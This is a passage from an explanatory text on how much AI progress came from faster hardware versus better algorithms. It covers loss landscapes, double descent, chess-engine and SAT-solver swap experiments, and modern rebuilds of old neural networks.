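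The first worry comes partly from picturing a landscape with hills and valleys. A dip that is closed on all sides is easy to imagine with two weights, but for such a dip to form with a thousand weights, the error has to curve upwards in a thousand directions at once. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Most places where the slope is zero would be saddle points, which have at least one way down.

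Unlike coin tosses, the directions in a real network aren't independent. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) traces the more careful version of this argument to models of disordered magnets and notes that nobody has verified its assumptions for practical networks.

Mathematicians have proved firmer results for special cases. In networks whose neurons only add and multiply, with no thresholds or curves, every local minimum of the squared error is as good as the best. In deeper networks of this kind, gradient descent can still reach very flat saddle points that are hard to leave. For networks with bent-line responses and enough surplus weights, Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that all the best settings form one connected region. The theorem also implies that a route leads there from any starting point without the error ever rising above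 its starting value. But gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it isn't guaranteed to find that route.

Another result explains why a larger network can be easier to train than a small one. If a small network is stuck, we can enlarge it by replacing one hidden neuron with two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. The larger network gives exactly the same answers, but the copies can change separately. One of those changes may lower the error, so a dead end in the small network can become a saddle point in the larger one.

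If this effect is strong in practice, the small networks researchers could run in 1981 were also harder to train than larger ones. The network Norvig gave up on may have needed more neurons as well as more time. But theory is still far from settling such cases. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why newer variants of gradient descent consistently beat the plain version at training large language models.

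### Why large networks need not memorise

The fear of overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the examples along with the pattern, was well founded. Suppose the true value of some quantity is always 1, and two noisy measurements give 0.9 at x = 1.0 and 1.1 at x = 1.1. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through both points. Its slope is 2, so at x = 5 it gives 8.9 instead of 1. When there are as many adjustable numbers as examples, only one solution fits the examples exactly, and it has to fit all the noise too.

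With more weights than examples, many solutions fit, and the result depends on which one training finds. If the only example has two inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2, any two weights that add up to 2 fit it, including 100 and −98. Gradient descent starting from 0, 0 changes both weights equally and stops at 1, 1, the smallest solution. Given a new input of 1, 0, these weights produce 1, while 100 and −98 would produce 100. Training finds the small weights because of where it starts and how it updates them, without an explicit rule favoring small weights.

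As a network grows, its error on new examples can therefore follow a curve called double descent. The error falls at first, rises to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. A theorem by Hastie and colleagues, set out in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), gives the part of the curve beyond the peak for linear regression with purely random inputs. If r is the number of weights per example, the error on new examples approaches

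S(1 − 1/r) + N/(r − 1)

where S measures the strength of the true pattern and N the noise. With S = 1 and N = 0.2, the error is 2.09 at r = 1.1 and only 0.70 at r = 2. But at r = 10 it is back up to 0.92, close to the error of 1 that comes from always answering zero. The formula accounts for the peak and the fall after it, but not for networks that keep improving as they grow.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, extend the explanation by deriving double descent as a phase transition in training, comparable to freezing. At this transition, training no longer explores all the settings available to it. Huang and Deng report exact accounts of the error peak for linear regression and for other methods in which only the last layer learns, but no complete account for deep networks.

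*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that double descent matters little in practice. Developers routinely stop training early or penalise large weights, and the peak is then not expected to appear. The peak is also generally absent from scaling studies of language models. So although double descent is a counterexample to the old rule that a model with more weights than examples must fail, it doesn't explain why language models improve with size.

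The example with weights 1 and 1 illustrates a more general idea, that training favours simple solutions. Simon and colleagues describe this idea as widely believed but precisely characterised only in highly specific settings. For deep networks, nobody has established whether "simple" means small weights, short descriptions or something else. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a related gap, the lack of a theory that takes account of the features a network has learned instead of treating the network as an arbitrary member of a large class.

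### When extra compute is wasted

The scaling law with a single C assumes that someone spends the compute sensibly. Training cost is roughly the number of weights times the number of examples. Let N and D be the factors by which the model and the data have grown, and suppose that

reducible error = ½·N^(−0.1) + ½·D^(−0.1)

If model size and data both grow a thousandfold, computation rises a millionfold and the error falls from 1 to 0.50, as in the earlier table. If the whole increase goes into a larger model and the data stay the same, the error falls only to 0.63, and it never drops below 0.5 however large the model becomes. The error also levels off if the model stays small and only the amount of text grows. Thompson and colleagues make this point about models that lack weights for something that matters, whose performance levels off however much computation they use.

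The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a researcher in 1975 with a computer from 2026 would still have needed training data.

Some methods gain little from more computation, even when data are plentiful. Once a program has counted every pair of letters in its text, further computation doesn't change the counts. Samuel's fixed list of features limited his checkers program in a similar way. By contrast, a faster computer could have simulated more random association units for Rosenblatt's perceptron, giving it more features to choose from.

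Theorists have studied networks similar to that enlarged perceptron. In one mathematical limit of very wide networks, the hidden neurons hardly change during training, so the network in effect learns by reweighting a fixed set of features. Such a network can fit its examples and improve with more data. But Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks that learn features need fewer examples when the answer depends on a few hidden combinations of the inputs. So a perceptron with a million random units would probably have outperformed the Mark I but needed far more examples than a network trained by backpropagation.

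### What could be proved and what had to be measured

The amount of computation a search needs depends only on b, the number of moves available at each position, and d, the number of moves it looks ahead. Shannon did the calculation for plain minimax in 1950, and the alpha-beta formula can also be worked out by hand. Anyone who knew that formula could have calculated how much deeper a machine a thousand times faster would search.

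Mathematicians also proved in the early 1960s that the perceptron rule finds a solution whenever one exists. The short proof begins by treating the threshold as one more weight and reversing the sign of every example whose answer should be 0, so that a correct weighted sum is always positive. Suppose some list of weights u, scaled to length 1, gives every example a sum of at least m, and no example is longer than R. Let w be the weights after k corrections, starting from zero.

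- Each correction adds an example to w, which raises the overlap between w and u by at least m. After k corrections the overlap is at least km.
- The rule corrects w only when it gets an example wrong, so the squared length of w grows by at most R² each time. After k corrections, w is no longer than R√k.
- The overlap cannot exceed the length of w. So km ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/m)².

If no example vector is longer than 1 and a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections, however many examples it sees. This guarantee gives no reason to expect gains from a bigger computer, since the rule changes nothing after its last correction. It also does not apply to exclusive-or, where no straight boundary separates the classes, or to training hidden layers.

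Researchers measured scaling exponents before they could explain them, and they are still looking for the reason. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the model's design across realistic cases. They cite one recent step in that direction, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which considers the case where only the amount of text limits the model.

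Cagnetta and colleagues start from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The link between words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P words, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√P. A model can learn from a real link only if it stands out from chance, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Shannon showed that longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume the reducible part of that uncertainty shrinks as n^(−γ). Together, these imply that the reducible error falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

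Researchers measured γ at about 0.33 for a collection of simple children's stories. If β were 1, a value chosen here for illustration, halving the reducible error would take about 70 times as much text. The exponents they predicted from the measured values closely matched those of Transformers trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and for tables of word sequences like Shannon's, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. That would explain why the same extra text helps some methods much more than others. Nobody could have made this prediction in 1960, because estimating γ required training Transformers. Counting long sequences directly would have taken an impossible amount of text.

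Extending a fitted curve is also riskier than extending a derived one. The alpha-beta formula is derived, so it holds at 20 plies for the same reason it holds at four. No derivation guarantees that a measured exponent will hold for the next thousandfold increase in compute, or that a trend over time will last another year. Cotra and Denain found that the trend in OpenAI's loss figures broke in early 2026.

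## Old and new search programs run on old and new computers

Chess ratings don't separate the effect of the computer from that of the program, because the leading programs usually get faster machines and better code together. In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to two changes: the association had moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead. Two other rating lists kept their old computers that year. Their top ratings also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less, the same amount that the average program on the Swedish list gained.

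A swap experiment deliberately makes such a comparison by running old and new programs on both old and new machines. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good experiment of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to separate the effects of better software and bigger computers from the gains that come when software suits bigger computers.

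His design has two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the old machine, and the tester cuts the new program's compute until the two play evenly. In the second, the new program runs on the modern machine, and the tester raises the old program's compute until it catches up. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's compute in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the modern machine's compute in the second. The new software then reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the old machine's scale and 10,000 at the modern machine's, and the difference comes from its adaptation to larger machines.

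### What one more ply is worth

The simplest experiment is to keep the program fixed and change only how far it looks ahead. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this with Belle, a chess machine he built with Joe Condon. Belle began in the early 1970s as ordinary software that examined 200 positions a second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and by 1981 special circuits had raised its speed to about 160,000 positions a second. The machine cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

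Thompson played copies of Belle against each other in 20-game matches, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. The copy that searched four plies beat the copy that searched three by 16 points to 4. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists an average gain of 246 Elo points per ply for this experiment, and 217 for a second one that went up to nine plies. If each further ply multiplies the number of positions searched by 5.5, close to the √35 ≈ 5.9 of ideal alpha-beta, 246 points per ply equals 100 points per doubling of speed.

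In the second experiment the gains seemed to shrink at higher ratings, but Heinz points out that 20 games are too few to establish that. If the deeper copy scores 15 out of 20, its estimated lead is 191 Elo points. By his formula, the 95% margin of error puts that score between 56% and 94%, or a lead of 42 to 477 points. A match this short can't show whether an extra ply is worth 100 points or 250.

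The average gain per ply is more trustworthy than the shape of the curve. In the 1990s other researchers ran the same kind of match with the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk, and their averages all fell between 195 and 232 points per ply. To measure the shape, Heinz played 17,150 games between copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths from five to twelve plies. The gains shrank as depth increased, with 95% confidence, and a re-analysis by Haworth found the evidence stronger than Heinz had calculated. When Heinz extended the experiment to 24,000 games, he found that the gain per ply fell from 169 points at six plies to 84 at twelve. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses hardly changed.

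Tests of Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, cover a wider range. In each match, the program played a copy of itself that could examine twice as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Elo points gained |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

There were eleven doublings, including those left out of the table, and the first four produced more than half of the total gain. Bernstein's 1957 program scored about 2,800 positions a move, which is at the steep end of this curve. If older programs have similarly shaped curves, extra speed would have helped them more than it helps a modern program.

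### Deep Blue

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his early goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5. It averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches in that match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). That is almost 800 times Belle's speed. In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and it followed forcing lines much further. Thompson later recalled estimating from his Belle results that 12 or 13 plies would be about world-champion level.

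An earlier Deep Blue was already searching 50 to 100 million positions a second when it lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480. They spent most of the time between the matches redesigning the scoring formula, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. At Belle's rate of 100 rating points per doubling of speed, going from 50–100 million positions a second to 126 million would be worth between 33 and 133 points, and the later experiments suggest a lower rate at this depth. Six games are too few to show how much each change contributed. Campbell and colleagues wrote that the success "was not the result of any one factor".

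Deep Blue's hardware was also less effective than its size suggests. When 480 chips search one tree, some sit idle and others examine positions that a single chip would have skipped. Campbell and colleagues put the efficiency at roughly 8% to 12%, so the 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60 chips used at full efficiency. The team also left out newer methods of discarding unpromising moves because they didn't think the evidence was good enough, though they later thought these methods might have helped a great deal.

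Quiescence search, an old idea, helped programs more than most hardware upgrades did. A program that uses it keeps following captures past its depth limit until the position is calm, much as Turing did by hand. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search makes a program examine two to four times as many positions, while four more plies can multiply the number by a thousand. By those figures, quiescence search helped about as much as a computer 250 to 500 times faster would have.

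### A modern program on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov if it ran a modern program. A hardware overhang exists when current machines could already run a much better program than anyone has written. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with a hand-written scoring formula, and weakened it by limiting how many positions it could examine.

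On a modern computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Hippke estimated that its rating would fall to Kasparov's 2850 on a machine running 68 million instructions a second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, ran about 70 million. So a home computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did.

The size of the overhang depends on the comparison. Hsu calculated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of about 8 trillion ordinary instructions a second, more than 100,000 times what the 486 could do. Hippke's estimate is a factor of 100 to 1,000, or about ten years, because he compared Stockfish with the best home-computer programs of each period. Those programs ran on the same kind of machine, so his smaller figure is a better measure of what the software added. The gap shrank on still slower machines from the 1980s, where even Stockfish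 could do little.

Hippke converted positions into instructions per second by matching old benchmark results, without ever running the program on a 486. He thought his speed estimates were probably off by about 20% and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. Memory is a bigger concern, because he left it at a modern level and a 1994 home computer had much less.

Ratings from games between copies of a program may also exaggerate how much weaker it gets when it runs slower. If they do, Stockfish 8 would have been stronger on the 486 than he estimated, which would support his conclusion.

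The larger difficulty is that a 1994 machine's ability to run Stockfish 8 doesn't show that anyone could have written it then. Christiano warned that modern chess programs may contain knowledge that people obtained with large computers, by having programs play huge numbers of games or by working out endgames exhaustively. A programmer in 1994 would have had to find the same improvements with 1994 machines. Hippke's result therefore shows that home computers were fast enough for champion-level chess, but it leaves open whether anyone could have discovered the program sooner without faster computers to test it on.

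### An old program on a modern computer

Christiano also wanted the opposite test, and Hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. This suggests a very large gap, but a rating can't be calculated from a result with no wins or draws.

Even that sign is hard to interpret. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 1990s Pentium, against 3544 for Stockfish 13. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,129 points lower should still score one or two points in 1,000 games. A modern computer should have narrowed the gap, and a player rated 600 points lower should score about 30. Either faster hardware helped Rebel much less than expected, or something in the set-up held it back. The second explanation is plausible because Rebel had to communicate through an adaptor that used up time.

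Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good home computer became about eight times faster, and giving Stockfish 3 that much extra compute raised its rating by 189 points.

Hippke then compared the 189 points with the gap between the two versions. That gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches, which were between versions of the same program, and 379 points on a rating list that includes many other programs. The 189 points are 30% of the first figure and 50% of the second, so Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of the progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms.

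This division is flawed because the 631-point gap comes from matches on equal machines. It already measures software alone, so the hardware gain should be added to it. The total is then 820 points, of which hardware supplied 23%. The factors of compute give another estimate, which doesn't depend on ratings. Software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of eight is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%, which is again less than software's share.

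All these games were blitz, with 30 seconds or less per game. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but hadn't tested any. Stockfish 13 also scores positions with a small neural network, which Stockfish 3 did not have, so part of its advantage came from machine learning rather than better tree search.

The two Stockfish versions are only eight years apart, and both date from a time when computers were already fast. Kasparov's guess about Turing's rules is still about the best evidence of how a chess program from the 1940s or 1950s would do today. Researchers have also estimated the statistical relationship between chess ratings and computing power, but such estimates can't replace a test of the program itself.

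### The time leap challenge

The most complete swap experiment used logic puzzles called SAT (short for satisfiability) problems. Each problem is a list of statements about variables that can be true or false, and the task is to find values that make every statement true. For example, the statements might be "A or B", "not A, or C", and "not A, or not C". If A were true, C would have to be both true and false, so A must be false and B must be true.

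Programs called SAT solvers do this for problems with thousands of variables. The classic method, from papers of 1960 and 1962, guesses a value, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. It can run into the same contradiction repeatedly in different parts of the search. In the late 1990s researchers added conflict learning. After a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and records a new statement that forbids the combination. In the example, it would record "not A" and never try A again, whatever it later guessed about other variables.

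Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They used a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and a computer bought in 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes per problem on 200 problems. The old solvers were hard to find because some source code had disappeared along with its developers' web pages. A colleague supplied the oldest solver, GRASP.

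| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73, average 53 | 71 to 93, average 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106, average 94 | 188 to 195, average 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. But the two teams tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it.

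The bottom right figure matters more for dividing the credit. From a baseline of 53 problems, the new computer alone adds 27 and the new software alone adds 41. If these effects added up, the two together would solve 121 problems, but they solve 191, so the other 70 need both.

No single percentage describes the hardware's share, because the same data give different shares depending on which upgrade comes first. If the hardware comes first, it adds 27 of the 138 extra problems, or 20%, and the software adds the remaining 111. If the software comes first, it adds 41, and the hardware adds the remaining 97, or 70%.

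Part of this combined effect comes from measuring performance by the number of problems solved. If a problem takes 1,000 times too long, neither a computer that is 50 times faster nor a program that is 50 times more efficient will solve it in time, but the two together are 2,500 times faster and will. This happens even if the new computer speeds up the old and new programs equally.

But the results also show signs of the adaptation that Christiano asked about. MapleSAT, the 2019 competition winner, solved the most problems on the 2019 computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, GRASP led on the 1999 computer with 73 problems and siege came last with 37, but on the 2019 computer GRASP solved only 76 and siege solved 93.

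Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written versions of the old and new methods in the same plain style. Knuth's version of the classic method solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one. When another program simplified each problem first, it solved four on the older computer and 45 on the newer one. His version with conflict learning went from 31 to 98. Two decades of faster hardware therefore didn't help the classic method on its own, but helped it a great deal when it was combined with simplification or conflict learning.

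The set-up may have favoured one side or the other. The solvers used only one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory per problem, so the 2019 computer couldn't use all its advantages. The problems came from collections associated with competitions in 2009 and 2012, which the new solvers' developers could have practised on. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, checked for such a bias by running winning solvers from three decades on one computer with six sets of problems, the oldest from 2002. Newer solvers generally did better on every set, including the oldest. (These researchers write solvers or help to run the competition, as they acknowledge.)

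In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), Fichte, his colleagues and Daniel Le Berre looked back on the experiment and concluded that algorithmic progress "dominates" in SAT solving. That claim goes further than the results in the table, which support the original team's 2020 judgement that there was no clear winner.

### Learned scoring and search

Hand-written knowledge helped little in Go, where a typical position allows many more moves than one in chess and nobody had found a good scoring formula. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to score positions and suggest moves worth trying. DeepMind reported that an earlier version had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

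AlphaGo did far more work on each position than Deep Blue. Its move-suggesting network had about 3.9 million weights and applied them at each of the board's 361 points, which takes about 2.8 billion FLOP per position. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of up to 40,000 instructions per position, or about 70,000 times less. If AlphaGo examined 5,000 times fewer positions, it still did about 14 times as much arithmetic overall. This comparison is rough because an instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, and it leaves out the computation used to train the networks before the match.

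*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor that started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing itself. For each move, the network produces candidates, and a tree search examines them and usually finds a better choice. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices and results, so the next search starts from better candidates. Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, but AlphaZero's network can also create its own features.

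A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a recent Go program, reaches a strong amateur level on one processor core with hardly any search, which older programs couldn't do even on large clusters. The commenter saw this as evidence favouring hardware over software, because the network's skill came from training that only new hardware had made practical. A swap experiment that counts only the compute used during play would leave out the compute used in training.

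Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size, and another program already played perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave a fixed reference point for the ratings. Training all the networks took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

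Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones noted, only as a curious coincidence, that a much simpler contest gives the same result. If each player picks random numbers and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many picks wins two thirds of the time. The gains in Hex stayed steady until play was nearly perfect, while those with Fritz and Houdini tapered off sooner. In Heinz's experiment, the shrinking gains appeared as more frequent draws. Hex has no draws, so some of the flattening in chess may be a property of chess.

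Jones then varied how many positions each trained network could examine before moving. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, so a program that had needed to examine 150 positions a move could play equally well by examining ten. This substitution stops once the search is down to a single position. Jones was surprised, having expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggested an explanation: search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Training is also done only once, while search is repeated at every move, so extra training becomes more worthwhile the more games a program plays.

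Designers have to balance these demands. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, fitted similar curves to the games Connect Four and Pentago. If the curves also hold for Go and chess, AlphaZero's network should have been up to 100 times larger for the training compute it used. They warned that Go and chess are much more complex than the games they tested, and that a smaller network chooses its moves faster.

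Language models that reason at length before they answer make a similar trade. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published graphs showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for training, and likewise for answering. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders could not calculate an exchange rate like Jones's.

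Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, a free learned program modelled on AlphaZero, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium of the 1990s, with about twice the compute that Stockfish 8 needs for the same level. A home computer from the time of Deep Blue could therefore have run a learned program strong enough to challenge Kasparov, if its memory could hold the network. Training that network would have taken far more computation than playing a match with it.

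## Old neural networks rebuilt with modern hardware and methods

A faster computer lets a chess program look further ahead and play better moves without any change to its code, but it only lets a neural network finish training sooner. To get better answers from the network, someone has to use the extra speed for a larger network, more training examples or more passes through them. Researchers have done this with several old kinds of network. Others have kept an old network at its original size and updated its methods.

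### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he believes this was the earliest practical use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The network was convolutional and small, with about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 weights. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 small grey images, going through the full set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation.

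Karpathy rewrote LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition program and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while LeCun's team had reported 102 errors. The extra speed doesn't explain the difference, because both versions made the same number of passes through the training data. The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection called MNIST and picked the same number of them at random. He also had to guess some details that LeCun's team had left out, such as the wiring between two of the layers. His 82 errors are therefore a fair baseline for measuring the effect of his own changes, but they only roughly reproduce the 1989 result.

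He then added modern methods one at a time, keeping the network's size almost unchanged.

| Version | Training images | Errors in 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| + modern error measure | 7,291 | 87 |
| + AdamW | 7,291 | 72 |
| + shifted images | 7,291 | 43 |
| + dropout and new response curve | 7,291 | 32 |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All changes, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

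The modern error measure depends on the probability the network gives to the right digit, much like the log-perplexity of a language model. Using it cut the errors on the training images to zero but did not reduce those on the test images, a clear case of overfitting. AdamW is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The largest gains came from two methods that reduce overfitting. Karpathy shifted the training images by up to a pixel, so the network trained on slightly different pictures in each pass. He also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

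A 1989 workstation could have run all the methods Karpathy added. They made training take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun. But Karpathy already knew which methods to try, and each trial took him only minutes, while thirty trials on the Sun would have taken about a year.

The result with more data also depended on more computation. Karpathy made 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 5 million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original training. This would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. The new images were also necessary, since extra passes through the small collection alone had not helped much.

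Modern methods cut the errors to 39% of the baseline, and more data cut them to 66%. If these effects were independent, combining them would have left 21 errors, close to the 24 Karpathy found. The test is too small to support a firmer conclusion, since chance could easily change a count of 24 by five. He also judged every change on the same 2,007 digits, which probably makes the later results look slightly too good.

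After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a tiny Transformer of about the same size, but it did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. He didn't train a larger network to test this, but he reasoned that many inventions of the following 33 years, such as residual connections, become useful only in much larger networks.

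### Plain networks with far more computation

LeCun's network was designed for images. In a plain multi-layer network, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, so nothing in the design is specific to images. By 2010 many researchers doubted that plain networks with many layers could learn well, because the corrections in backpropagation tend to shrink as they pass back through the layers, so the early layers hardly change.

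Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain neural networks just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation to train networks with up to nine hidden layers and 12 million weights. Training ran about 40 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The best earlier methods, which used convolutional networks and in one case an extra stage of training for each layer, had misread 39 and 40. A lead of four digits could easily be luck, but the plain network had at least matched them. In 2003, a plain network with a single hidden layer had misread 70. The best network took 114.5 hours to train. On an ordinary processor, the same run would have taken about half a year.

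The result from Cireşan and colleagues is some of the strongest evidence for the importance of computing power, though they also combined the old algorithm with a newer method. Before each pass, they rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credited these distortions with preventing overfitting. MNIST digits are also an easy case for a plain network, because they are all centred and scaled to the same size.

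Plain networks do much worse on photographs. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained some with up to 124 million weights. The networks receive each picture as one long list of numbers, so shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference. The table compares them with ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network with residual connections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, and the ImageNet test has 1,000.

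| Correct answers (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Plain network, first trained on 12 million other pictures | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet18, no extra pictures | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

The extra pictures let the plain network overtake ResNet18 on the two easier tests, but ResNet18 had none. On ImageNet the plain network stayed 18 points behind even with both advantages. Part of this gap may come from image size, because only the plain network used pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

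Bachmann and colleagues found that the plain network's errors fell along a regular curve as compute grew, as they do for newer designs, but the plain network needed more examples. With 100 times as much compute, it did best with about 5 times as many weights and 20 times as many pictures, whereas a Transformer would do best with about 10 times as many of each. Unlike a convolutional network, the plain network has to learn what an object looks like in each position, either from more examples or from shifted and cropped copies. A network trained on the 12 million pictures without such copies did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone with copies.

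These networks also used newer techniques, so even the simplest was not one that a researcher in the 1980s would have built. All of them had normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to keep them in a workable range, and the best also had residual connections. Bachmann and colleagues found that the networks needed normalization to train reliably at every size.

### Counting words in trillions of words of text

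Shannon's word tables have had a similar revival. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a counting model built from 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model does not store a table of sequences, because even a table of five-token sequences would have taken up 28 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

The program sorts the positions in its text collection alphabetically by what follows each one. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to one another in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. Counting works for phrases of any length and takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. To predict the next token, the program finds the longest ending of the given text that occurs in its collection and checks what came next there. If "cat sat on the" never occurs but "sat on the" does, it uses the counts for "sat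 on the".

Liu and colleagues tested their model with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test texts. Their model predicted 47% of the tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a model limited to sequences of five. When their model found a match for at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. Faster computers and more disk space had solved the storage problem, but long matches were still scarce, and the median match was only six tokens long.

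The model can't replace a neural network. It often gives zero probability to the token that actually comes next, which makes its log-perplexity infinite, so it can't be compared directly with neural models on that measure. In early text-generation tests, combining its predictions with a neural network's could make the text worse, because it sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens.

Counting can improve a neural network's predictions, though. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from counting with those of Llama 2, a Transformer with up to 70 billion weights. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Adding the counts lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama 2 from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-weight version with the counts did better, at 4.42, than the 70-billion-weight one without them. So counting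 at this scale captures some things that a large neural network misses, mostly by storing exact phrases.

### Measuring what a new design saves

The digit, photograph and word-counting tests measure success differently, so we can't compare their results directly. A common measure is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an old method needs to match a new one. If a new design reaches a certain loss with 10¹⁷ FLOP and the old design needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 10.

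In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure the algorithmic gains behind language models between 2012 and 2023. They ran experiments called ablations, in which they took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights, swapped in one older part at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

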